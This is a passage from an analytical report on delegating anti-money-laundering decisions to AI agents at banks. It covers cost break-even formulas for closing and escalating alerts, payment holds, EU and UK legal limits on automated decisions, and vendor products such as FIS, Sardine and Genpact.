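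For example, if 4 percent of a bank's alerts are reportable, 10,000 alerts include 400 reportable ones. Even if the agent correctly closes all 9,600 innocent alerts, it can wrongly close only five of the 400 and keep its share of wrong closures below the break-even of 0.06 percent. It therefore has to catch about 99 percent of the reportable alerts. In a test in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a language model working alone escalated only 60 percent of the suspicious alerts. A model with that record would wrongly close 160 of the 400, and at least 1.6 percent of its closures would be wrong, about 27 times the break-even. Unlike an agent, the model could not retrieve further evidence, so a good agent should do better. The paper's full system, which did retrieve evidence, scored 0.62 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 0.41 for the model alone.

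The bank also has to show that p is low enough. If people check n of the agent's proposed closures and find no mistakes, the bank can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below p only when

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies this formula to software that reads financial documents. It finds that showing an error rate below 0.1 percent takes about 2,995 cases without an error, and showing one below 0.06 percent takes almost 5,000. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Ten alerts about the same restaurant are not independent, so a bank would need more cases than the formula gives.

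A low p is easiest to defend when a person can check the basis for it. In *How Compliance Teams Are Putting AI Agents to Work in AML/KYC*, a panel hosted by the vendor Castellum.AI, compliance consultant Christina Rea-Baxter recommended starting with duplicate alerts. If an analyst closed an alert yesterday and the same deposits raise another one today, p for the new alert is roughly the analyst's error rate. Another panellist, Matthew Hunt, said the greatest risk tends to lie in the least digitised countries, where information is held by local people rather than published online. An agent that searches for news about a company there and finds nothing may propose closing the alert, although the empty result hardly changes p.

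### When reviewers also make mistakes

The test so far assumes that the reviewer is always right. Suppose the reviewer wrongly closes a share q of the reportable alerts. Review then costs R plus p × q × M, so the agent should close alone when

p < R / ((1 − q)M)

If reviewers miss 20 percent of reportable alerts, the break-even rises from 0.06 to 0.075 percent. If they also escalate 5 percent of innocent alerts, at $600 each, the average review costs about $30 more and the break-even rises to about 0.15 percent. If reviewers approve whatever the agent proposes, they miss every reportable alert it proposes to close, so q is 100 percent for those alerts and the bank spends $30 on each review without catching any.

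There is little evidence on the size of q, the share of reportable alerts that the reviewer misses. Sardine reports that its agents reached 100 percent precision in some cases, compared with less than 95 percent for human reviewers working in pairs. These are the vendor's own figures, and they don't measure q, because precision is the share of a reviewer's decisions of one kind that were right. The value of q also varies a lot. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), a paper on assigning fraud alerts to reviewers with limited time, simulates reviewers whose chance of error depends on the case. An analyst who rarely misses structuring may be poor at spotting a shell company, so a bank should estimate q for each type of alert.

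The same reasoning, which weighs the cost of a review against the expected cost of an error, works for decisions in both directions. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, trace this comparison to Chow, who studied when a classifier should decline to decide. They apply it to a model that predicts whether a river will be too warm for salmon. In their illustration, a review costs 1 unit, a false alarm 3 and a missed warm day 100. If the reviewer is always right, a person should check a "safe" prediction when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 percent, and a "warm" prediction only when that chance exceeds 33 percent.

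This result supports requiring an agent to be surer before it acts alone in the direction where a mistake is worse, but it does not support a ban, because an agent that is sure enough should still act. The detection-protecting rule also assumes that no agent can ever be sure enough about a closure, or that no bank can verify that it is. That assumption depends heavily on M.

### Why a wrong closure is hard to price

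M matters more than any other number in the test because its plausible range is wide. If a review costs $30, the break-even error rate is 0.6 percent when M is $5,000 and 0.0006 percent when M is $5 million. Many agents might meet the looser limit. A bank would need to check about 500,000 closures and find no errors to show that an agent meets the stricter one.

Most wrong closures probably do little harm. Swift, the bank messaging network, says that less than 10 percent of suspicious activity reports are of immediate use to law enforcement. McKinsey's *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime* (2020) estimates that nobody acts on 80 to 90 percent of filed reports. If so, a missed report would usually have changed nothing, at least in the short term, though a report that nobody uses this year can still help an investigation later.

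A few wrong closures are very expensive. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 have no consequences and one lets a criminal network operate for years, at a cost of $50 million in harm and penalties. The average cost is then $50,000 per wrong closure. But a bank could make several hundred wrong closures, see no losses and wrongly conclude that M is close to zero.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. A bank counting only its own would include fines, legal fees and the cost of reviewing old alerts. Since the FFIEC tells examiners not to criticise a bank for one missed report if the bank followed its process, M for a single mistake might be small. The victims of the crime would give a much higher figure. A compliance officer who enters a number for M has to decide, without a formula, how much weight to give those victims.

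Agents complicate M further because they repeat their mistakes. An analyst may miss one suspicious restaurant, but an agent that accepts "busy season" as an explanation for any increase in cash will accept it from every restaurant, and a launderer who discovers this can keep using it. The test treats each alert separately, so it understates the harm from an error that the agent repeats.

These problems justify caution about closures, but they apply to human closures too. No bank knows M for its analysts' mistakes, yet banks let junior staff close alerts. Castellum.AI, which sells such an agent, argues in *Agentic AI* that agents can make first-level manual review unnecessary by closing obvious false positives, with a written rationale, and escalating the rest. The argument is still reasonable for alerts where p is clearly tiny, because a large error in M is then less likely to change the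 decision. If only one alert in 100,000 is reportable, letting the agent close alerts alone is cheaper than a $30 review of each one for any M below $3 million.

### What escalation costs

The detection-protecting rule treats escalation as the safe direction, and so does the customer-protecting rule. The same kind of calculation shows that it isn't automatically safe. When an agent escalates an alert alone, it skips the $30 first-level review. If the alert turns out to be innocent, the bank has wasted a $600 investigation. With a perfect first-level analyst, skipping that review makes sense only when

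(1 − p) × $600 < $30

so the agent would have to be right about 95 percent of its escalations. If the analyst wrongly closes 20 percent of reportable alerts, the first-level review carries an extra expected cost of 0.2 × p × $50,000, and the requirement drops to about 5 percent. The case for letting agents escalate alone therefore depends mostly on analysts' mistakes, and only slightly on escalation being cheap. In the triage test above, 31 percent of the alerts that the language model escalated were suspicious, which clears the lower bar easily and falls far short of the higher one.

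Some teams have no first-level analyst to skip. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on computer security alerts, considers only whether to escalate an alert. It sets the threshold for escalating at the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. With the invented figures used here, the threshold is 600/50,600, or about 1.2 percent. The paper also escalates very uncertain alerts that fall slightly below the threshold. That seems sensible for one alert, but an agent that is often uncertain could fill the investigators' queue.

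Delay also matters, and it can count for or against escalation. Sending a fast-moving fraud straight to an investigator saves time, but every needless escalation makes the next case wait longer. Drawing on the firm's consulting experience, EY's *Rethinking transaction monitoring for AML* blames backlogs for responses too slow to keep up with suspicious transactions. Innocent people wait as well. Sardine reports that new customers at one client spent up to 20 days in the queue for identity checks. When reviewers are already busy, R is more than an analyst's wages, because time spent on one alert is taken from another.

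Escalation can harm customers in other ways too. An investigator may ask the restaurant owner for invoices, supplier contracts and the source of every deposit, without being able to explain the suspicion. The investigator may also read a fluent summary in which the agent argues that the deposits look like structuring. Since missed reports draw penalties and unnecessary ones rarely do, filing is the easy choice. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering professionals, describes what can follow when a bank reports a customer whose cash withdrawals resemble structuring. The bank then reviews the customer frequently, going through their transactions again each time. If those reviews produce more reports, the customer may meet the bank's criteria for closing the account.

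An agent that cannot restrict anyone can therefore still start the process that ends in a closed account. People make each decision along the way, but they all see a file that has already been flagged as suspicious. A bank that adopts the customer-protecting rule for its customers' sake should also limit needless escalations, for example by requiring a minimum share of them to lead to further action.

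### Card declines and short holds

Card payments are an exception to the customer-protecting rule. Banks already let machines decline them, and a declined payment is an adverse outcome. Hsu and colleagues place these decisions in T4, their highest tier. They are made in milliseconds, too fast for a person to review. A flat ban on automated adverse outcomes would end this practice, and few customers would welcome that.

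Fast scoring models with fixed limits decide whether to approve card payments in shops. Starling's agent takes up to 17 seconds to investigate an alert, which is far too slow for that. The exception for card declines shows that automated adverse outcomes can be acceptable, but not that a language model should impose them.

They also raise the question of whether a short payment hold is more like a card decline or more like closing an account. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a wrong two-hour hold costs the customer $50 in trouble and that failing to stop a fraudulent payment costs $5,000. A hold is worthwhile when

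p × $5,000 > (1 − p) × $50

which means that p has to exceed about 1 percent. On these figures, an agent could hold many payments without waiting for a person.

No similar calculation supports automatic account closure. The hold has already stopped the money, so a person can take the rest of the day to decide about the account, and the delay does little harm. Automated closure would take away the human decision that the hold allows time for. That difference doesn't depend on the exact costs, but it does depend on the hold ending. An agent that can renew its own two-hour hold can freeze an account for a month without using the "restrict account" permission. A bank that allows automated holds should therefore set a maximum length, forbid the agent to renew them, and require a person to review the payment before the hold expires.

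Reversibility alone does not justify a hold. Hsu and colleagues class holds and card blocks together as partially reversible, but the two can affect customers very differently. A customer whose card is declined knows immediately and can often confirm the payment or use another card. When a bank holds a payment on suspicion of money laundering, the secrecy rules may prevent it from giving any explanation, and if the payment was rent or wages, a two-hour delay can matter.

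The 1 percent threshold also means that up to 99 of every 100 held payments could be legitimate. The bank may find that acceptable because customers bear the $50 cost. If the bank counts only its own cost, say $1 for an automated message, the threshold drops to 0.02 percent, or almost 5,000 legitimate payments held for each fraudulent one. The best argument for the customer-protecting rule is that the customers harmed by wrong restrictions have no part in setting the threshold and often can't complain effectively. A firm requirement for a human decision protects them even when the bank ignores their costs. A similar concern is part of the reason EU law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions.

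### Applying the rules row by row

The best case for the detection-protecting rule also rests on a problem that the bank's figures leave out. A wrong closure produces no complaint, loss or correction that would show the bank its estimates of p and M are wrong. The bank shouldn't let software repeat a mistake thousands of times when the bank has no way to learn from it. Zyphe's "Suggest" mode puts this into practice. The Castellum.AI panel took a similar position in general terms, leaving final determinations to people. Unit21's *How AI Agents for Financial Crime Run the Full Compliance Lifecycle* describes automatic closure as something customers must switch on for each agent and queue. That default is cautious, although Unit21 also promotes the option.

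This argument weakens when a bank can find its wrong closures, for example by checking a random sample of closed alerts. For small structuring alerts on low-risk customers, a bank may have thousands of past decisions and a steady supply of new ones to check, so the break-even test is a better guide than a ban. For terrorist financing, it may have only a handful of cases, an M that nobody can estimate and no way to show that p is low, so a person should close those alerts. The sample matrix therefore allows agents to close a narrow set of structuring alerts alone, but no cases that have reached Level 2.

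The rule that protects customers should vary less between rows, because the customer's position changes less. A person should still decide account closures, refusals and long freezes, however accurate the agent is. Short holds can be an exception if they expire automatically and a person checks them.

How a bank tunes its agent also affects which decisions the agent gets right. Sardine made its onboarding agent cautious because it considers a wrong approval worse than a wrong refusal. When compliance officers checked the agent's work, they agreed with 100 percent of its approvals but only 90 percent of its refusals. The officers could see the agent's recommendations, which may have influenced them, and even 100 percent agreement is weak evidence about rare errors unless they checked thousands of approvals. Still, one would expect a cautious agent to be more accurate when it approves people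 than when it refuses them, because it approves only the easy cases. Under the detection-protecting rule, that agent could act alone only on refusals, which it gets wrong more often than approvals.

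## Decisions that the law keeps for people

From 10 July 2027, a bank in the European Union could not let an onboarding agent like Sardine's approve or refuse customers alone. Article 76(5) of *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, requires a person to take part in both decisions. This is the clearest legal limit on how a bank may fill in its delegation matrix, although it leaves most of the rows about alerts open.

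### What Article 76(5) requires

Article 76(5) begins by allowing banks to adopt decisions that result from automated processes, including AI systems, if they meet conditions on data, human involvement and explanation.

The system may process only data the bank obtained under the Regulation's chapter on customer due diligence. For the restaurant owner, that includes the declared business, the expected activity and the deposits. It probably also includes the results of a news search, if the bank runs the search as part of its due diligence. It is less clear whether the system may use information from other banks, because a different chapter governs the partnerships in which banks share data on higher-risk customers. An agent that bases a decision on that information may therefore break the data limit.

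Some decisions also need "meaningful human intervention". The list covers any decision to

- enter into or maintain a business relationship, or refuse to do so;
- carry out an occasional transaction, meaning one outside a continuing relationship, or refuse to do so;
- increase or decrease the extent of due diligence on a customer.

Finally, the customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicion report.

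The list requires human intervention whether a decision favors the customer or not. A bank cannot let an agent approve applicants alone and send only the refusals to a person, as the customer-protecting rule would allow, or do the reverse. The same applies to due diligence. Under the sample matrix, a person must already make any decision to raise a customer's risk rating, and an EU bank would need a matching row for decisions to lower it. The stated purpose of the human intervention is to make the decision accurate and appropriate, and favorable decisions can be inaccurate too.

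This could be expensive for a bank that opens accounts online within minutes, since it approves most of its applicants. The cost depends on what "meaningful human intervention" means, which Article 76(5) does not define. On a strict reading, a person must consider every listed decision before it takes effect, while on a looser one it might be enough for staff to check samples and step in when something looks wrong. The strict reading fits the text better, because the requirement applies to "any decision" on the list. But even if a person looks at every file before the decision takes effect, the intervention is not meaningful if they only glance at it for two seconds.

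### Closing and escalating alerts

The list in Article 76(5) does not include alert closure. That makes sense for a personal data provision, which mainly protects customers, but it means the list does nothing to prevent wrong closures.

The limits of the list are less clear. If an investigator is deciding whether to keep a customer, closing the case amounts to a decision to maintain the relationship, and a person must take part. Escalation can also come close to a listed decision, because monitoring a customer's transactions is itself a due diligence measure. Sending one restaurant alert to an investigator probably doesn't increase the extent of due diligence, but a rule that moves the owner to closer monitoring after three escalations probably does. So EU law may restrict some automated escalations without restricting routine closures, which is the opposite of the detection-protecting rule.

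The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, has addressed automated closure more directly in draft guidelines on how banks should keep customer information current and monitor transactions. It invited comments on them in its *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* (2026). According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, banks should close monitoring outputs, such as alerts, automatically only when automated analysis finds no suspicious or unusual activity and no other material risk indicators. AMLA evidently expects some alerts to close without a person's decision. CMS expects the final guidelines in the last quarter of 2026, so the condition could still change.

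The part about suspicious activity may not restrict agents much, because the agent can do the automated analysis itself. An agent that wrongly accepts "busy season" as an explanation will find nothing suspicious and close the alert. The part about other risk indicators could restrict agents more. The Regulation's annex of higher-risk factors includes cash-intensive businesses, and restaurants are a common example. If a bank treats that factor as material, its agent could not close the restaurant alert even when the deposits match last year's.

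The draft may leave banks to settle such questions themselves. The Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026) complains that AMLA uses "materially" in several other places without defining it, and predicts that national authorities will each interpret it differently. The association represents payment companies, including PayPal, Revolut and Stripe, which would benefit from clear and narrow duties. Still, two banks using the same agent could easily reach different answers about the restaurant.

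The Electronic Money Association also wants AMLA to clarify how much a bank must know about a tool it buys. The draft does not require full technical interpretability of the model, but a bank needs enough information from its supplier to oversee, challenge and explain the tool. The association argues that this information should not include source code, model parameters or training data. This seems reasonable for an agent that reviews alerts. An analyst who wants to know why the agent proposed closing the restaurant alert would learn far more from a record of the evidence it retrieved than from its source code.

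Privacy First (2026), a Dutch foundation that campaigns on privacy, wants AMLA to go much further and ban both private firms and public authorities from using automated risk profiling to fight crime. It cites evidence that Dutch banks' checks led to widespread discrimination, including against people with foreign-sounding names, and objects that the draft does not address the position of customers.

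AMLA could hardly impose such a ban through guidelines, because Article 76(5) permits automated decisions. Privacy First argues in the same response that the guidelines may only clarify the Regulation, not create new rules. Its concern about customers is stronger for actions that are not on the list in Article 76(5). For example, an agent could subject people with foreign-sounding names to extra questions and delays by escalating them more often than others, without making any decision on the list.

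Neither the Regulation nor AMLA appears to have defined meaningful human intervention. AMLA's draft guidelines come under a different article, on monitoring. A compliance team preparing for July 2027 therefore has to choose its own standard for the listed decisions and may have to change it later.

### Payment holds and suspicion reports

The list covers refusing an occasional transaction but does not include holding a payment for an existing customer. The restaurant owner has an account, so a hold on one of the owner's payments would normally fall outside the list. The National Law Review's *EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority Finalises Three Technical Standards on AML/CFT Requirements* reports that AMLA finished standards on 1 October 2026 that distinguish an occasional transaction from a business relationship, and sent them to the European Commission for adoption. These standards should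 make the distinction clearer.

Other parts of the Regulation may require the hold. Under Article 71, a bank that suspects a transaction involves criminal money normally must not carry it out until it has filed a report and followed any instructions from the authorities. If it receives no contrary instructions within three working days of reporting, it may proceed after assessing the risk. An agent that holds a payment until a person can review it could help the bank comply.

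A long suspension is harder to defend. The draft guidelines let a bank suspend transactions temporarily while it waits for missing customer information, but the Electronic Money Association points out that they set no maximum length. If an agent kept renewing a suspension for months, the bank would in effect be refusing to maintain the relationship, which is a decision on the list. This is another reason to forbid an agent from renewing its own holds.

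Under Article 69(6), European Union law requires a bank's compliance officer to send suspicion reports to the national authority that receives them. The article does not specify who must form the suspicion, so an agent may gather the evidence, draft the report and recommend filing. A bank could try to let the agent decide whether to file and have the officer only send the report, but the officer would then be putting their name to a judgement they had not made.

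Under Article 77, a bank must keep a record of its assessment even when it decides not to file a report. The record must include the information the bank considered and the result, and the bank normally keeps it for five years after the customer relationship ends. US banks have no equivalent duty, according to FinCEN's 2025 clarification. An EU bank that lets an agent close alerts should make it save the evidence and reasons for each closure, because at least some of those closures will count as assessments.

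The sample matrix lacks a row for sharing AI-generated material with other banks. Banks in an information-sharing partnership may share such material only if the process had adequate human oversight. An agent that writes a good summary of the restaurant case may not send it to another bank without that oversight.

### Explaining a decision without revealing the investigation

The customer's right to an explanation can conflict with the secrecy rules. Article 76(5) makes an exception to that right for suspicion reports, but Article 73 also forbids the bank to reveal that it is assessing or has assessed the customer's transactions for suspicion, or that it is carrying out a money-laundering analysis.

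Suppose the bank reviews the restaurant owner's deposits and files no report, but closes the account because the owner never supplied invoices. If an automated process contributed to that decision, the owner may ask for an explanation and challenge the outcome. The exception for reports doesn't clearly apply, because the bank filed none. But the bank isn't allowed to mention its assessment of the deposits. It can probably say that it lacked documents it needed to keep the account open, which is true but incomplete.

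It would be safer to give an agent that writes such letters only the facts the customer may know than to rely on an instruction to be discreet, because the agent would then have nothing secret to repeat. A person also has to handle the customer's challenge carefully, because a customer who asks about the missing invoices can easily go on to ask why the bank wanted them.

### When a recommendation counts as the decision

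Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already limits automated decisions by EU banks. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards.

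Article 22 protects only individuals, so it covers the restaurant owner if they trade under their own name, but it doesn't cover a limited company that holds the account. Article 76(5) refers to customers without making that distinction. Among the decisions in a matrix, Article 22 matters most for refused applications, closed accounts and long freezes. When an agent closes an alert, usually nothing changes for the customer, so Article 22 probably doesn't apply, even if nobody reviews the closure.

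The EU's Court of Justice made it much less certain that a bank can avoid Article 22 by letting agents only recommend when it ruled in December 2023 on SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to disclose and erase data about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but refused to reveal the weights it gave to different facts. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

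The Court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The lender would then have to explain the score to the applicant but might not have the information to do so, and the agency that knew how the score worked would have no duty to explain it.

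The ruling does not apply in exactly the same way to an agent inside a bank. SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, whereas the bank is usually responsible for both the agent's proposal and the analyst's approval. This leaves less of a gap in the customer's protection, because the customer can hold the bank to account for both. But a similar question remains about whether the person really decides. In guidelines from 2018, EU data-protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

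Suppose an agent recommends closing 200 customers' accounts and an analyst approves 199 of them in under a minute each. The bank would struggle to show that the analyst decided anything, and a court could treat the agent's recommendation as the decision. The approval rate alone would not prove that the analyst had merely gone along with the agent, since a very good agent would also get very few corrections. The bank would have a better defence if the analyst had opened the transactions, read the customers' replies and written reasons missing from the agent's summary.

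The same reasoning may apply to an earlier step. If an agent escalates the restaurant alert with a summary that describes the deposits as structuring, and everyone afterwards relies on that summary until the bank closes the account, the summary could count as the decision. It probably would not if the investigator checked the deposits independently.

From July 2027, Article 76(5) may provide the legal authorisation that Article 22 requires for some automated decisions. It would not authorise account closures that staff approve without real review, because it requires meaningful human intervention in those decisions. It might authorise an automated payment hold, which is not on the list of decisions that need human intervention, if the bank meets the conditions on data and explanation. No court has yet had the chance to rule on how the two articles apply together.

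### The UK's more permissive rule

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. UK data-protection law now generally allows significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, as long as the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Under these rules, a UK bank can often let an agent refuse an application and involve a person afterwards.

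Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnicity. The Act also created a new legal ground for processing personal data, called recognised legitimate interests, which covers detecting and preventing crime. An organisation that relies on this ground for a significant decision may not make the decision solely by automated means. A financial crime team could accept this restriction unnecessarily by choosing the ground that sounds right for its work, when banks can often rely on their legal duty to monitor customers instead.

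The question in SCHUFA also arises in the UK, where organisations judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. If an analyst merely approves what the agent proposes, a bank in the EU may have made a decision it was not allowed to make, while a bank in the UK may only owe the customer the safeguards for an automated decision. Those safeguards can still be awkward to provide when an explanation might tip the customer off.

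Under the UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017, staff pass their suspicions to a nominated officer, who must consider them and decide whether there are grounds for suspicion. This assigns the judgement to a person more explicitly than the EU's rule that the compliance officer sends the suspicion report.

| Determination | EU banks from July 2027 | UK banks |
|---|---|---|
| Close a routine alert | Agent may act alone, though AMLA's draft sets conditions | Agent may act alone |
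| Escalate an alert | Agent may act alone, unless this raises the level of due diligence | Agent may act alone |
| Raise or lower due diligence | Person must take part | Agent may act alone, with safeguards if the effect is significant |
| Accept or refuse a customer | Person must take part | Agent may act alone, with safeguards |
| Hold an existing customer's payment | Not on the list, but Article 22 of the GDPR may apply | Agent may act alone, with safeguards if the effect is significant |
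| Report a suspicion | Compliance officer sends the report | Nominated officer decides |
| End a relationship | Person must take part | Agent may act alone, with safeguards |

The table covers only the rules discussed here and assumes that a UK bank's decisions fall outside the limits on using sensitive data and on relying on the crime-prevention ground. Other laws and supervisors' expectations may narrow these permissions.

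### Whether regulators reject AI as the final actor

Banks and their advisers often describe the limits in stronger terms. KPMG's *Mind the gaps* states that "Regulators simply won't accept AI as the final actor on a case disposition", the decision on how a case ends. The article draws partly on 2026 interviews with 20 compliance leaders at US banks. It cites no law, regulator or enforcement case for this claim, and KPMG sells services that include the human investigators such a rule would require.

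KPMG quotes a senior financial crime specialist at a large bank who makes a narrower claim, that a computer cannot be the last actor in the log of a SAR decision. The specialist called this a regulatory reality. The UK's nominated-officer rule supports the claim, and the EU's rule on sending reports partly supports it. In the United States, the FFIEC manual describes the decision maker as a person or a committee, which reflects what examiners expect but is not a law against automated decisions.

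KPMG extends this from SAR decisions to the outcome of every case, but the legal texts don't support that. The list in Article 76(5) doesn't include alert closure, and AMLA's draft sets conditions for closing alerts automatically, which suggests that regulators don't reject the practice altogether. KPMG's article also reports that AI agents eliminate 80 to 90 percent of false-positive alerts in sanctions screening, though this figure comes from the interviews and isn't backed by published measurements. If the agents clear those alerts without a person's approval, they already make the final decision on most false positives.

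US banks have little official guidance on this question. According to Hsu and colleagues, the federal banking agencies' April 2026 model-risk guidance, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI. The exclusion neither permits nor forbids an agent to close alerts, but it means that a bank cannot cite the guidance as an agreed way to show that its agent is good enough. KPMG acknowledges that regulation of agents is still developing, which is hard to reconcile with its certainty about what regulators will accept.

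Caution is still a sensible response to that gap, because an examiner can criticise a weak process even when no rule mentions the technology. No bank wants to be the first to have to explain several thousand wrong closures, so a compliance officer may reasonably keep a person involved in every closure. The bank can revisit that choice about supervisory risk when guidance or evidence improves, but a legal duty applies until lawmakers change it, however well the agent performs.

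A bank could add the reason to each cell of the matrix that requires a person. For an EU bank, "refuse an applicant" would cite Article 76(5), while "close a case at Level 2" might be marked as bank policy, with a date for the next review. If the bank labels both as regulatory requirements, nobody will think to question its policy on closing cases. Somebody may also automate refusals just as that becomes unlawful, if the bank treats both rules as preferences.

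## Agents that may only recommend or escalate

A bank that requires a person to close every case can still give an agent almost all the work leading up to that decision. A recommend-only agent can only propose an outcome, while an escalation-only agent can also escalate alerts without approval. FIS and the outsourcing company Genpact both launched recommend-only products in 2026. Banks that worry about how regulators would view an agent closing cases have an obvious reason to start with recommend-only agents.

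### From alert to decision

Suppose the monitoring software flags the restaurant owner's ten cash deposits. The alert lists the rule that triggered it and the deposit amounts and dates. The agent can start work before an analyst looks at the case. The Paypers reports that FIS's agent gathers evidence when the case opens by connecting to the bank's account and transaction systems.

According to FIS (2026), the agent compares the alert with the customer's type, past activity and expected behaviour before it gathers the rest of the evidence. This order helps it choose what to look for. For a restaurant, for example, checking last summer's deposits is more useful than searching for foreign transfers. But it also makes the agent depend heavily on the customer's profile, so a launderer who described the business as cash-heavy when opening the account has already given the agent an innocent explanation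 for large cash deposits.

The agent then drafts a rationale and ties each statement to a source. The system tested in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* must cite an identified record in every paragraph and separate the evidence for its proposal from contradicting or missing evidence. For the restaurant, the agent might write that the deposits match last June's, that the owner made three of them at different branches on one day, and that the file contains no recent sales figures. It then proposes closing or escalating the alert.

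The analyst can accept, edit or reject the agent's proposal. A bank should record edits separately, because an analyst may agree with the outcome but delete a false reason for it. If the bank counts that as an acceptance, the agent's factual errors won't appear in its statistics. FIS's product logs the recommendation, the reasoning and the analyst's final decision, which would let a bank compare them later.

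### Sending alerts upward without asking

An agent in an escalation-only design does the same research. If it finds the restaurant's deposits suspicious, the alert goes to an investigator without a first-level analyst reading the summary first. An error the analyst might have caught, such as a deposit counted twice, reaches an investigator who may assume a colleague has already checked the facts. The bank can reduce this risk by marking the case as unreviewed and telling the investigator to start from the source records.

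Agents also hand alerts to people when they cannot finish the work. In Sardine's deployments, agents resolved about 55 percent of the more complex alerts, such as sanctions matches and negative news, and human reviewers received the rest. The agents had not necessarily found anything suspicious in the alerts they passed on. If a bank labels these alerts "escalated", the same as alerts with real warning signs, investigators cannot tell which cases are urgent, and customers with common names may collect a history of unwarranted escalations. Separate labels for unfinished alerts and suspicious ones would solve most of this.

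A recommend-only agent can have a smaller effect of the same kind by changing the order of the queue. FIS's first announcement, in May 2026, described an agent that would bring the highest-risk cases to investigators' attention. An alert the agent ranks last may wait for weeks, even though the agent has made no decision about it. A bank that lets an agent order the queue should have a row for setting priority in its delegation matrix, with a maximum waiting time.

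### Sardine's pathways from procedure to agent

Analysts normally follow standard operating procedures, the bank's written instructions for each type of review. Sardine's Agentic Oversight Framework uses these procedures to build Automated Resolution Pathways. Staff rewrite a procedure as a prompt, and the agent receives it with the relevant policy, data and case history. Sardine calls this training, but staff write and refine the instructions without retraining the underlying model. The agent can apply the written policy to a case that the fixed branches of an ordinary automated workflow don't cover, whereas someone has to rebuild those branches when a new fraud pattern appears.

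Sardine then tests the agent before it goes live. Once it is live, compliance officers accept or reject each of its decisions, which also provides a running measure of its accuracy. If that measure starts to drift, a separate system alerts the engineers, who start preparing a new version.

The framework borrows from the "four eyes" principle, under which two people review and approve a decision. In Sardine's version, the agent replaces one of them. A bank that previously had two people on each file would now have one, so the second check is useful only to the extent that this person reviews the file independently of the agent.

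The measure of accuracy is also a problem, because Sardine treats the human decision as correct but reports that reviewers frequently depart from the bank's policies. When the agent and an officer disagree, the officer may be wrong. To find out, someone would have to compare both answers with the written procedure, which may be vague. For example, an instruction to check whether deposits are "consistent with the business" makes sense to an analyst who has seen hundreds of restaurants, but it gives an agent little guidance.

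Sardine's figures come from agents that handled customer identity checks and sanctions screening in live systems for over three months, so they are weak evidence about transaction-monitoring alerts like the restaurant's. The agents resolved over 98 percent of the identity-check queue, where "resolved" means they reached an outcome, whether or not it was right. At one client, the average daily backlog fell from 14 hours to 41 minutes, and customers' average time in the queue fell to about two minutes.

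That last figure is hard to reconcile with human approval of every review. Either the measured time ends when the agent makes its proposal, or officers confirm the typical case within two minutes of its arrival, which would leave them very little time to look at the evidence.

### Amalgamated Bank's projections

FIS built its agent on Claude models, with help from their developer, the AI company Anthropic, and from Amalgamated Bank, a New York commercial bank. The agent can only recommend, although FIS's chief executive said in May that every bank wants "AI that acts, not just assists".

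Amalgamated expects the agent to cut Level 1 review time by more than 90 percent, Level 2 investigation time by about 98 percent, and the time spent preparing SAR narratives by more than 80 percent. The Paypers notes that these are projections, not results from live use. The bank compared its current workflows with the agent's expected capabilities, and it was still deploying the agent when FIS published the figures in October 2026. BMO, a Canadian bank, was also working with the agent in May, but FIS's October announcement includes no figures from BMO.

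The 98 percent cut projected for Level 2 would let an investigator handle 50 times as many cases. If an investigation takes two to eight hours, as Sanction Scanner estimates, the investigator would have about two to ten minutes to read the agent's summary, check the important sources and reach a conclusion.

Better data gathering alone cannot explain a 98 percent saving. By AnChain.AI's estimate, investigations would be only 40 to 60 percent shorter if the agent gathered all the data. The agent would also have to do nearly all the analysis and writing, and the investigator would have to trust most of that work. FIS does not specify whether its projected times include the analyst's review of the agent's work. If they don't, the bank's staff could save far less time even if the agent meets the projection.

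### Genpact's tool at AMP

Genpact already reviews millions of alerts a year for financial institutions, and its software is meant to replace that manual work. Genpact (2026) describes a group of agents that assess the customer's behaviour, analyse transactions, validate the profile, review earlier alerts and recommend the next step. Analysts make the final decisions, and the system takes no regulated action without human approval. AMP, a financial services company in Australia and New Zealand, is among the first to deploy it.

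Genpact expects the tool to cut handling time by up to 80 percent for the alerts it covers, and total cost by up to 40 percent. On its product page, Genpact labels both figures as projected estimates and limits the tool to low-risk Level 1 investigations. The head of AMP's bank praised the tool's potential to reduce manual effort but gave no results.

Even if handling time falls by 80 percent, the bank still has to pay for software, integration, supervision and the harder cases, which may explain the gap between the two figures. Genpact also projects up to 20 percent fewer false positives. The agents review alerts that another system has already raised, so they can't stop it from flagging the restaurant. They might reduce needless escalations, or the bank might use their findings to adjust its monitoring rules. These are different benefits, and a buyer should ask which one Genpact means.

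### What McKinsey has seen at banks

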